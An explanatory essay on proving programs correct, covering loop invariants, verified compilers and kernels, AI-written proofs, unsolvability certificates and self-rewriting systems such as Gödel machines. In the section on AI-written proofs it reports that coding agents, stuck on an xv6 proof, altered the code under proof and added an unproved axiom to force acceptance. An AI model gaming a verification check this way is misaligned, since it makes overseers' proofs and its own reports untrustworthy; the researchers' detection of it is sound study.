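- **Mathematical induction** deals with loops, which repeat the same instructions. If a statement is true before a loop starts, and each pass through the loop keeps it true, then it is true after any number of passes. Such a statement is an invariant.
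- **Abstraction** is relying on what a sub-procedure does without considering how it works.

### A program for finding remainders

Dijkstra's main example finds the remainder from dividing one whole number, a, by another, d. It requires a to be at least 0 and d to be greater than 0. The program keeps track of two numbers, r and dd (a single number with a two-letter name):

1. Set r to a and dd to d.
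2. While dd ≤ r, double dd.
3. While dd ≠ d, halve dd and then, if dd ≤ r, subtract dd from r.

When the program stops, r is the remainder. For example, suppose a is 100 and d is 7. Step 2 doubles dd from 7 to 14, 28, 56 and 112, then stops because 112 is greater than 100. Step 3 then makes four passes:

| dd after halving | r before | Action | r after | Remainder of r on division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
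| 56 | 100 | subtract 56 | 44 | 2 |
| 28 | 44 | subtract 28 | 16 | 2 |
| 14 | 16 | subtract 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | none | 2 | 2 |

This shows that the program works for 100 and 7. The table also suggests two invariants that could explain why the program works for all other numbers. After each pass, r is at least 0 and less than dd, and r leaves the same remainder as a on division by d.

To prove them, we first show that dd is always d multiplied by a power of two. It starts at d, and the program only doubles it and then halves it again. Step 2 must end, because d is greater than 0 and repeated doubling eventually takes dd past r. Step 3 must end too, after as many halvings as there were doublings.

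The first invariant is 0 ≤ r < dd. It is true when step 2 ends, because dd is then greater than r, and r still equals a, which isn't negative. Now suppose it is true before some pass through step 3. After the program halves dd, r is less than 2 × dd, which leaves two cases:

- If dd ≤ r, then r is at least dd but less than 2 × dd. Subtracting dd leaves a number that is at least 0 and less than dd.
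- If dd > r, the program doesn't change r, which is already less than dd.

The invariant is therefore true after the pass as well. By induction, it is true after every pass.

The second invariant is that a and r leave the same remainder when divided by d. It is true at the start because r equals a. After that, the program changes r only by subtracting dd, which is a multiple of d, and subtracting a multiple of d never changes the remainder.

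When the program stops, dd equals d, so r is at least 0 and less than d. A number in that range is its own remainder when divided by d. Since a and r leave the same remainder, r is the remainder of a.

For 27-bit numbers like those in Dijkstra's multiplier, step 3 can make up to 27 passes, each with or without a subtraction. That gives about 134 million paths through the program. The proof covers all of them with two cases, and it also covers numbers of any other size.

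Dijkstra admitted that the length of a similar proof, for a simple search loop, infuriated him. He didn't expect programmers to write one for every loop. He suggested that they could instead prove common constructions once and refer to them by name, as mathematicians do with theorems. He also took the proof's length as a warning to keep programs simple.

### Proving each part once

The remainder program has a precondition, that a is at least 0 and d is greater than 0, and a postcondition, that r is the remainder. The proof guarantees that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition will hold at the end. It guarantees nothing if d is 0, because step 2 would then double 0 forever.

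Suppose the delivery robot assigns parcels to d lockers by dividing each parcel's number by d and using the remainder. To prove that every parcel gets a valid locker, the robot's programmer only has to show that there is at least one locker and no parcel has a negative number. The programmer doesn't have to read the remainder program or redo its proof. If someone replaces that program with a faster version that has the same precondition and postcondition, the proof about the lockers still holds. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, by contrast, replacing a learned skill with a separately trained version ruined most combinations.

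Proving each part once also keeps the work from growing with the number of paths. A program with thirty yes-or-no choices in a row has more than a billion paths. If each choice has a postcondition that the next can rely on, the proof needs only sixty cases, two for each choice. Dijkstra wanted the effort of understanding a program to be proportional to its length.

Preconditions and postconditions work like the start sets and end states in a learned skill model, and a program can use them the same way to check a chain. But a skill model generalises from a sample of runs, whereas a proof covers every state that satisfies the precondition. The work saved depends on keeping postconditions short. If each part of a program can affect every other part, describing what one part does may take nearly as much work as describing the whole program.

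### Testing a compiler that has a proof

Proofs about large programs are too long for people to check reliably by hand, so researchers write them in a form that a program called a proof checker can verify step by step. One of the best-known examples is the proof for CompCert, a compiler that translates code written in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. The proof shows that much of this translation preserves the meaning of the code.

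In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

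CompCert had bugs too, but the mistranslations came from outside the proved stages. Six bugs were in the unproved front end, which prepared the C code for those stages. For example, the front end mistranslated a comparison between −1 and 1. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the process rejected the faulty code.

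Yang and colleagues' random tests found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rewrite the code to make it faster. The tests found none in CompCert's middle stages in about six years of processor time. Random tests can't prove that there were none, but this difference is good evidence that the proof helped.

CompCert can still fail to translate a program, which is inconvenient but safer than silently mistranslating it. According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, later random tests found cases in which its final stages stopped with an internal error.

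### An operating system with a proof

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware on behalf of all other programs, so a bug in it can do damage anywhere. seL4 is a very small kernel with a specification, which states exactly what it is supposed to do, and a proof that its C code does only what the specification allows. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and the original proof covered 7,500 of them. That proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages.

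In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimated that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About 9 person-years of the proof work went into tools that other projects could use. The first stage of the proof, which linked the specification to a detailed design, took 8 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into establishing invariants. Linking the design to the C code took another 3 person-years.

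Before work on that last stage began in earnest, student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof then uncovered another 144. These counts show how many defects were left after ordinary use, but they aren't a fair comparison between testing and proof, because nobody had tested the code systematically.

Changes to the kernel require changes to the proof. Small improvements that took a day to program took two or three days to prove correct. However, later proofs could build on the first. Klein and colleagues proved that programs running on seL4 can't change data without permission, and this proof took only about seven months of one person's work. They proved this about the short specification, and the original proof guaranteed that it was also true of the code.

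The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found the proved code departing from its specification. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of unproved code in the kernel, such as its startup code. This is the project's own account, but the difference is hard to explain unless the proof helped.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Until recently, few programs had proofs because writing them took so many years. AI systems have begun to change this. They are well suited to the task because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so the overconfidence that makes models poor judges of their own code does much less harm.

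Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that earlier AI systems proved only about 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted. Kan and colleagues instead used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it one lemma (a smaller theorem used in larger proofs) at a time. If the checker rejected a proof, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to thirty times.

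The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of the standard library of the programming language Rust. But people had already stated and proved these lemmas, and the model may have seen some of the proofs in training.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes how Claude Code proved one stage of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The researchers guided it in ordinary language but wrote none of the proof. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof was 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours, whereas a comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

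AI systems can also write both the program and the proof. Lean (2026), the project behind a proof checker of the same name, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved the new version correct. The work took about 660 Claude Code sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The original main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, was that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data. The number of such inputs has about 2.6 billion digits.

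Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to prove facts about the whole xv6 operating-system kernel. It has 6,657 lines of code, and its developers had not designed it with proof in mind. The proof took 102 days and is about 1.6 million lines long. It covers every order in which eight processor cores and several devices can act, as well as power cuts at any moment. For example, it shows that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. Claude Code wrote the proof, but the two researchers planned it in detail, and their instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

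The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one of them through the precondition of a sub-procedure called iget, which takes a file's number and returns the file's record. Another process might delete the file and reuse its number, so the precondition requires evidence that this can't happen. The proof could not be completed for the code that follows file paths, because that code didn't always have this evidence. The code could continue through a directory that another process had already deleted, which could crash the system.

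The agents sometimes tried to get around a proof they couldn't complete. In one attempt they changed the code of xv6, and in another they added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the first because the agents couldn't alter the official copy, and the second because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the final theorem. The proof had been impossible because of another bug in xv6. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but someone still has to check that the axioms are acceptable and that the theorem is about the right program.

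### What a proof takes for granted

To the objection that real computers don't have perfect arithmetic, Dijkstra replied that a proof should state which properties of the arithmetic it relies on. The remainder program needs exact whole numbers from 0 to 2a, because step 2 can raise dd to nearly twice a.

Suppose a computer stores each number in eight bits, so it can represent only −128 to 127, and numbers above 127 wrap around to negative ones. Dividing 100 by 7 works, because dd never goes above 112. But when the program divides 120 by 10, dd doubles from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, which the computer stores as −96. Since −96 is less than 120, the program keeps doubling. dd becomes 64, then −128, then 0, and the program doubles 0 forever. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false on this computer.

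The specification may also leave out something important. A program that returned its input unchanged as the compressed version would satisfy the main theorem about lean-zip, although lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format. The theorem about "hello world" limits what xv6 can print but doesn't require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it does. Their theorems also don't rule out one program's data leaking to another.

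The problem becomes harder if AI systems also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that did this with almost no human work. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But a theorem is useful only if it describes what people want the program to do, and a proof checker can't determine that.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with proofs. Each system had several computers working together over a network. They found 16 bugs:

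- Eleven were in the code that connected the proved program to the network and the disk. For example, one server assumed that it would always receive a request in one piece, and crashed when only part of a request arrived.
- Three were in the tools for checking the proofs. Two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications. One of them didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice.

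Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved rules that the computers used to coordinate their work. Mature systems without proofs had many bugs in their coordination rules.

AI-written proofs have the same weak points. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million random tests on lean-zip without knowing that the code had a proof. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs and another bug in the unproved part of lean-zip that opens archive files. Because of the second bug, a 156-byte file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash the program.

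The checking process can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in which Lean's mathematical definition of a text operation disagreed with its compiled code. In some cases the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Anyone who accepted both results could derive a contradiction and use it to prove anything. The flaw affected only proofs that trusted the results of compiled code, and Lean lists this trust as an extra axiom. The flaw was not in Lean's core checker, and the developers fixed it within five days.

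### Testing the assumptions

Proofs still leave people with less to trust, and they can test what remains. The faulty parts that Fonseca and colleagues found typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The tests they built for those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The seL4 project also runs hundreds of tests after every change to the code. Some cover the unproved parts, and others check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

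Researchers can also replace assumptions with proofs. seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but researchers spent a further two person-years proving that the processor's instructions match the C code. CompCert's main developer extended its proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported. People can guard against mistakes in a proof checker by running the same proof through several independent checkers. Lean has at least four, including one written in Lean itself.

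Some assumptions will always need testing, especially for a robot, because no proof can guarantee that a hinge will turn. But a proof can establish that a chain of ten skills will succeed if each skill produces the result its postcondition specifies, so the chain can fail only if at least one skill fails to produce that result. If each skill fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the chance that the chain fails is below 10 × 1/1,000, or 1%, even if the failures are related.

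The robot can therefore test its skills separately. If each of its fifty skills passes about 6,900 runs in a row, the robot can be 95% confident that all fifty are this reliable, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That takes 345,000 runs in total, and the result applies to every ten-step chain the proof covers. But the tests must resemble the situations in which the chains use each skill, because one skill may leave the robot in a position that satisfies the next skill's precondition but never came up in testing.

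## How can a program establish that it cannot do something?

To prove that a program cannot do something, one has to rule out every chain of skills it could run, rather than check a single chain as in a proof of success.

Suppose a program stores one number, which starts at 0, and has three sub-procedures that add 4, add 6 and subtract 10. The program can never reach 7, because 0 is even and each sub-procedure turns an even number into another even number. Running a billion chains that fail to reach 7 wouldn't prove this, because those failures don't rule out success on the next chain. Listing the states the program can reach wouldn't prove it either, because the list never ends.

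Evenness is an invariant, like those in the proof of Dijkstra's remainder program. Dijkstra's program has to run its instructions in a fixed order, but the evenness argument holds for any order a program chooses.

### A set of states with no way out

The same argument works for any program whose states and sub-procedures we can describe exactly. We need a set of states, S, with three properties:

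1. S contains the starting state.
2. S is closed, which means that no sub-procedure leads from a state in S to a state outside it.
3. S contains no goal state.

Such a set is a certificate that the program cannot reach the goal. The proof is by induction. By the first property, the program starts in S. By the second property, if it is in S after some number of steps, it is still in S one step later, whichever sub-procedure it runs. It is therefore always in S, so by the third property it never reaches a goal state.

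Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, also proved the converse, that a certificate exists whenever a goal is unreachable. The set of all reachable states is such a certificate, because any step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state.

S may also contain states that the program can't reach, and including them often makes S easier to describe. If our program loses the sub-procedure that subtracts 10, it can no longer reach 2, but the even numbers are still a certificate for 7. They are not a certificate for 2, because 2 is even, but the set containing 0 and every whole number from 4 upwards is.

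### The fifteen puzzle

In the fifteen puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four box with one empty space, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the space. In 1880, a dentist named Charles Pevey offered a set of teeth worth $25 to anyone who could put the tiles in order starting with only 14 and 15 swapped. A proof that this was impossible had appeared in 1879. In *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions*, Christen, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) report that nobody ever claimed this prize or the larger ones that followed.

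To see why, trace a path that runs left to right along the top row, right to left along the second, and so on down the box. Then count the pairs of tiles that come in the wrong order along this path, compared with the solved puzzle. There is one such pair at the start (14 and 15) and none in the solved puzzle. The player can make two kinds of move:

- Sliding a tile sideways moves it to the next place on the path, so the order of the tiles stays the same.
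- Sliding a tile up or down moves it past 0, 2, 4 or 6 other tiles. Its order relative to each of them switches from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and an even number of switches always changes the count by an even number. For example, if three pairs become wrong and one becomes right, the count rises by 2.

The count starts at 1, so it stays odd and never reaches 0. The set of arrangements with an odd count is therefore a certificate. It contains half of the roughly 21 trillion arrangements, and no sequence of moves leads from one half to the other.

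Christen and colleagues wrote a program that finds arguments like this by itself. It looks at pairs of facts, such as "tile 14 is in the top left corner and tile 15 is next to it", and tries to select pairs so that no move changes whether the number of selected pairs with both facts true is odd or even. That number must also be odd in one of the start and goal positions and even in the other. These requirements form a system of equations, which a computer can solve efficiently, where each unknown is 1 if the program selects a pair and 0 if it doesn't.

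The program proved all 20 sliding-tile tasks from a 2016 planning competition impossible, while the competition's winner proved 10 impossible. It also proved 50 versions of the 24-tile puzzle impossible, taking about 98 minutes for each, although the puzzle has about 1.6 × 10^25 arrangements. But it found such arguments in only 3 of the 15 kinds of task that Christen and colleagues tried. When it finds none, the task may be either possible or impossible.

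### Certificates that a separate program can check

When a planning program finds a plan, anyone can check it by following its steps. When it finds none, it usually just reports that no solution exists, and a bug may have caused that report. To discourage guessing, a 2016 planning competition disqualified programs from a whole group of tasks if they wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

Eriksson and colleagues modified a planning program to produce a certificate whenever it concludes that no plan exists, and they wrote a separate program to check the certificates. The certificate describes the set S with logical formulas about the facts that make up a state, because S usually contains far too many states to list.

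For example, suppose the delivery robot can push doors but not pull them, so it can't enter room 14. Let S be the set of states in which door 14 is shut and the robot is outside the room. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe the state, S contains 2^58 states, or about 2.9 × 10^17, but its description mentions only two facts. The checker confirms that S includes the starting state and no state with the robot inside room 14. It then tests separately whether each sub-procedure could lead out of S, so a robot with fifty sub-procedures needs only fifty of these closure tests. Driving can't take the robot through a shut door, pushing leaves door 14 shut, and the other sub-procedures affect neither fact.

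Certificates from real planning programs are often much longer. A typical program searches through states one by one and uses shortcuts to recognise dead ends, so its certificate has to account for every state it examined. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) tested such certificates on 697 unsolvable tasks, using two search methods. A program modified to produce certificates did so for 82% of the tasks that the original could prove unsolvable within half an hour. The checker, which had four hours for each certificate, confirmed 87% of them. The files ranged from a few kilobytes to more than 8.5 gigabytes and averaged about half a gigabyte.

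*A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) presents a second method, which builds the proof in stages. A state is called dead if no plan passes through it. Suppose a set of states T contains no goal state, and every sub-procedure leads from T either back into T or to a state already proved dead. Then every state in T is dead too. The proof is complete when the starting state is proved dead.

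This method lets a planning program combine evidence from different shortcuts and handle all the states it examined as one set. In an extreme case, the staged proof took up 60 kilobytes, while the earlier kind of certificate took up 19.2 gigabytes. In Eriksson's tests of the same two search methods, the program produced staged proofs about as often as certificates, and the checker confirmed 92% of the staged proofs.

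The checker rejected one planning program's proofs for two kinds of task, and Eriksson and colleagues found that the program's code didn't match the published description of its method.

Checkers can have bugs too. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, found that one part of the existing checker compared a set of actions with itself instead of with another set, so the test always passed. Someone could have carefully constructed a false proof that the checker would accept. Nicodemus was writing a new checker in Lean and a proof that it accepts only correct certificates, but the new checker could not yet process real certificates.

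*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a system for tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. A fast, unverified program does the search, but the translation of the task and the final check have been proved correct.

### Why some certificates must be very large

A short certificate is useless unless it is also easy to check. For example, "the set of all states reachable from the start" is a correct certificate for every impossible task, but checking that it contains no goal state means solving the original problem.

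Some impossible tasks probably have no certificate that is both short and quick to check. Deciding that a task is impossible is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding that a plan exists, so if every impossible task had such a certificate, every problem in PSPACE would have short proofs that a computer could check quickly. Computer scientists expect that some of these problems do not, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, certificates that are quick to check must sometimes grow faster than any fixed power of the length of the task's description.

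The hard cases include planning tasks that reproduce a long computation. A certificate that such a task is impossible has to show that the computation never ends in "yes", and any proof of this may have to be nearly as long as the computation itself.

### Four kinds of limit

A program that hasn't reached a goal may have run into any of the following:

| Kind of limit | What would establish it | What might remove it |
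|---|---|---|
| Impossible with these actions | A closed set that excludes the goal | A new action |
| Impossible within this time or memory | A closed set that takes time or memory into account | More time or memory |
| Impossible without missing information | A proof that every plan fails in some situation the program can't rule out | Finding the information |
| Not found yet | Nothing so far | Perhaps more searching |

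*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) defines certificates for lower limits on cost, which could be time, money or the number of steps. The closed set contains pairs of a state and the cost so far. For example, to show that our number program cannot get from 0 to 100 in 16 steps, we can use the set of all pairs in which the number is at most six times the number of steps. This set contains the starting pair, 0 after 0 steps, and it is closed because each step adds at most 6. In this set, 100 is paired only with 17 or more steps, so 16 steps are not enough. The program can do it in 17 steps by adding 6 sixteen times and then adding 4.

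Memory can matter just as much. If the program can store only the numbers from 0 to 9, it can't reach 2, and the set {0, 4, 6, 8} is a certificate. If it can store numbers up to 12, it can reach 2 by adding 6 twice and subtracting 10.

Suppose a robot has no information about the combination to a safe, which has a million possible combinations and locks permanently after three wrong tries. It is impossible to prove that the robot can't open the safe, because entering the right combination would work. But the robot has no plan that is sure to succeed, because whichever three combinations it tries, the right one could be any of the other 999,997.

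The robot may be able to find the combination on a slip of paper, but first it has to recognise that thinking harder won't help. McCarthy used the logician Kurt Gödel's idea of relative consistency to define exactly when a robot can't answer a question from memory. The robot shows that it could add either answer to what it already knows without creating a new contradiction. If "the first number is 17" and "the first number is not 17" both pass this test, the robot can't work out which is true by reasoning from memory.

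If a search runs out of time before finding a plan or a certificate, the program should report that the answer is unknown. It can keep looking for both, and whichever it finds first settles the question. But the search may take far too long or, if there are infinitely many states, never end.

### What one new tool changes

These proofs cover only the actions in the description. For example, anyone could have solved Pevey's puzzle by lifting two tiles out of the box. But the certificate makes it easy to tell which changes to the description matter.

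Suppose the robot gets a fifty-first sub-procedure, for pulling doors. The earlier tests of the certificate for room 14 still hold, so the checker only has to test the new sub-procedure. Pulling can open door 14, so the sub-procedure fails the test and the certificate is void. Similarly, a sub-procedure that adds 3 would void the proof that our number program can't reach 7, since 4 + 3 = 7, but one that adds 8 would leave the proof intact. Removing a sub-procedure never voids a certificate.

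Losing the certificate doesn't mean that the robot can now enter the room. Perhaps door 14 also needs a key card, which the robot doesn't have and can't get. The original set includes states in which the robot has a card, so pulling can lead out of it. If we add "the robot has no card" to the description, the resulting smaller set is closed, which proves that the robot still can't get in.

Mistakes in the description are a more serious problem. If a hard push occasionally breaks the latch on door 14, and the description leaves this out, the robot may "prove" that it can't enter a room that it can in fact enter. Tests may never reveal such a rare effect. Including an effect that never happens can't produce a false certificate, because if S is closed under every effect in the description, it is also closed under the ones that do happen. A program that uses a learned skill model to prove its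 limits should therefore include every effect it can't rule out. When it looks for a plan, it should rely only on effects it has good reason to expect.

Other people can also change what is possible. If a colleague might open door 14, the program has to include this among the actions, and S is then no longer closed. The robot can then prove only that it can't get in unless someone opens the door.

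*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes research on finding "excuses", which are changes to the starting state or to the description of the task that would make an impossible task possible. For room 14, one excuse is that the door was shut at the start, which the robot's owner could fix by leaving it open. Another is that the robot can't pull, which the owner could fix by fitting a gripper.

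## Can a program prove facts about its own behaviour?

A planning program can prove that the delivery robot will never enter room 14, but the proof is about a human-written description of the robot. To prove facts about itself, a program needs a description of its own code. It can have one, although a complete description may seem to require a description of the description, and so on without end.

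### A program that contains its own text

This instruction avoids the problem:

> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. The quoted words don't have to contain a further quotation, because the second copy comes from copying the first. A program in the language Python can do the same thing in two lines:

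```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line inserts the template's own text, in quotation marks, in place of %r and prints the result. (The code \n starts a new line, and %% prints a single percent sign.) The output is exactly the two lines of the program.

A longer program can use the same method and also do other work. Minsky pointed out that a machine can print its entire description and also carry out an arbitrarily complicated computation.

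According to *Machine Self-Reference*, the study of self-referring programs began with the logician Stephen Kleene. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, state his recursion theorem as follows. Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e):

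φₑ = φ_f(e),

where φₑ stands for what program e computes. For example, let f turn any program into one that prints the length of the original. The theorem then guarantees that some program prints the length of its own text. In practice, this means that a programmer can include the step "get my own text" in any program and then do anything with the result.

The robot could use its own code for the self-simulation Minsky described. While at its charging station, it could run the code on an imagined state in which door 12 is shut and the battery is low, and find out which route it would choose. Each simulation covers only one state, but a proof about the code could cover all of them.

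### Acting only on a proof

In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes outlined a "reasoning program" that chooses actions by proving that they will work. It stores most of its information as sentences in a formal language. These sentences describe what each sub-procedure does, how the world behaves, what the goals are and how much progress the program has made. The program looks for a strategy that provably solves its problem and carries out the first one it finds.

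Suppose the delivery robot works this way. It stores the sentences "Driving to door 12 leaves the robot in front of it" and "Pushing an unlocked door from in front opens it." If it also stores the information that door 12 is unlocked, it can prove that driving there and then pushing will open the door, so it sets off. A strategy may also include finding missing information, or consist entirely of reasoning, such as a search for a proof.

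McCarthy and Hayes separated the information such a program needs from the cleverness it needs to find a proof. To study the information alone, they imagined a simpler "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person supplies the proof one step at a time. The program checks each step and acts once the proof shows that it should.

Like the proofs about room 14, these proofs are only as reliable as the descriptions of the sub-procedures. The program also has no description of the code that searches for proofs, so it can't prove that a change to that code would help.

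### The parts of a Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The starting program divides its time between two jobs. One part deals with the surroundings and can be any existing problem-solving program. The other part searches for proofs, using axioms about the following:

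- **Hardware:** how each step of the computer changes its memory. One of Schmidhuber's examples specifies that the pointer to the next instruction moves forward by 64 bits unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- **Surroundings:** whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. This may be incomplete or consist of probabilities.
- **Goal:** a formula for utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its lifetime. Further axioms give the rewards and the costs of computing and acting.
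- **Its own code:** the contents of its memory at the start. Schmidhuber noted that this is possible because a program can print itself.

The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what is in part of the machine's memory at a particular time, so no proof can contain an invalid step. Recording memory can save work, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out its output. But some parts of memory change when the machine reads them, so it checks for this first and does not record those parts.

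The machine stores a candidate rewrite in one part of its memory and a switch, which is a single bit, in another. The switch is off at the start. Before the machine can turn it on, it has to prove a theorem of this form for some time t in the near future:

u(state at time t with the switch on) > u(state at time t with the switch off),

where u is the expected utility. If the last line of a proof has this form and there is still enough time before t, the machine turns on the switch, waits until t has passed and runs the rewrite. Nothing else can turn on the switch. The rewrite can replace all the software, and even the formula for utility, but a new formula must be better by the standards of the old one.

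The theorem includes a time because the value of a rewrite depends on how much time is left to benefit from it. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying, and it can improve the details later.

### Is every accepted rewrite the best one?

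A program that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite a Gödel machine accepts has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for another. If the machine doesn't make a rewrite, it keeps searching, so the utility of not making it already includes the expected benefit of every rewrite the machine might find later.

Suppose the delivery robot would make 10,000 more deliveries in its lifetime if it never changed, and 12,000 if it installed a new route planner. If it keeps searching, it can expect to find an even better planner within an hour and make about 15,000. Leaving the switch off is then worth about 15,000 deliveries, so the theorem is false for any rewrite that installs the first planner and ends the search. It may be true for a rewrite that installs the first planner and keeps searching, because the robot can then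 use that planner until it finds the better one.

The argument is valid, but "best" has a narrow meaning here. The machine compares a rewrite only with what its existing searcher would find if it kept searching. If that searcher is very slow, a small improvement now may be better than waiting, even if a far better program exists.

Schmidhuber also assumed that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would allow the machine to prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. The axioms about the hardware and surroundings must also be true, or at least accurate enough to show whether a rewrite is an improvement. If they wrongly state that the robot's motor never wears out, the robot could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement, even if the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber noted that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would prove statements about probabilities.

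The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever accept a rewrite. Because of Gödel's results on unprovable truths, even a machine with unlimited time may have to ignore some real improvements. A machine with limited time also has to ignore any improvements it can't prove in time.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Schmidhuber's suggested searcher gives each proof-writing program w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. It then works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. For example, a program with a probability of 2^−10 first runs in phase 10, for one step, and gets up to 1,024 steps in phase 20.

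This method is slower than the best proof-writing program by a constant factor of about 1/P(w). If w is 100 bits long, about the length of twelve typed characters, and has a probability of 2^−100, that factor is about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take about 40 trillion years. The searcher would need a much better initial guess about which programs are useful.

Some improvements should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it, only show which is higher.

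It is much harder to prove that a change will help a system built around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for testing code, which might help one model and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the model and what task it has. A proof would need axioms that describe both the training and the task exactly, and nobody has a short set that does.

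By 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, researchers had made limited progress on building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, had built a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change its own instructions and memory. The code could interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times a second. A program could disable itself, but it couldn't crash the underlying system.

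Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still working on how to describe the system's rules of operation within a program running on it. The proof searcher would also have to reason about code, including its own, while that code ran with limited resources. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs, was another possible obstacle.

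### Replacing proofs with test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues drops the requirement for a proof. It changes its own code and tests whether the new version does better on programming tasks. The system is a coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It can change its tools and working methods but not the language model.

It starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

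1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked.
2. The system analyses records of the parent's test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents attempt a further 140.

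Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. This happened twice in the history of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the rate on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view particular lines of a file instead of the whole file, replace small pieces of text, and make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%.

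Two comparisons suggest that self-change and the archive both mattered. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes. Without the archive, each change had to build on the latest version, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

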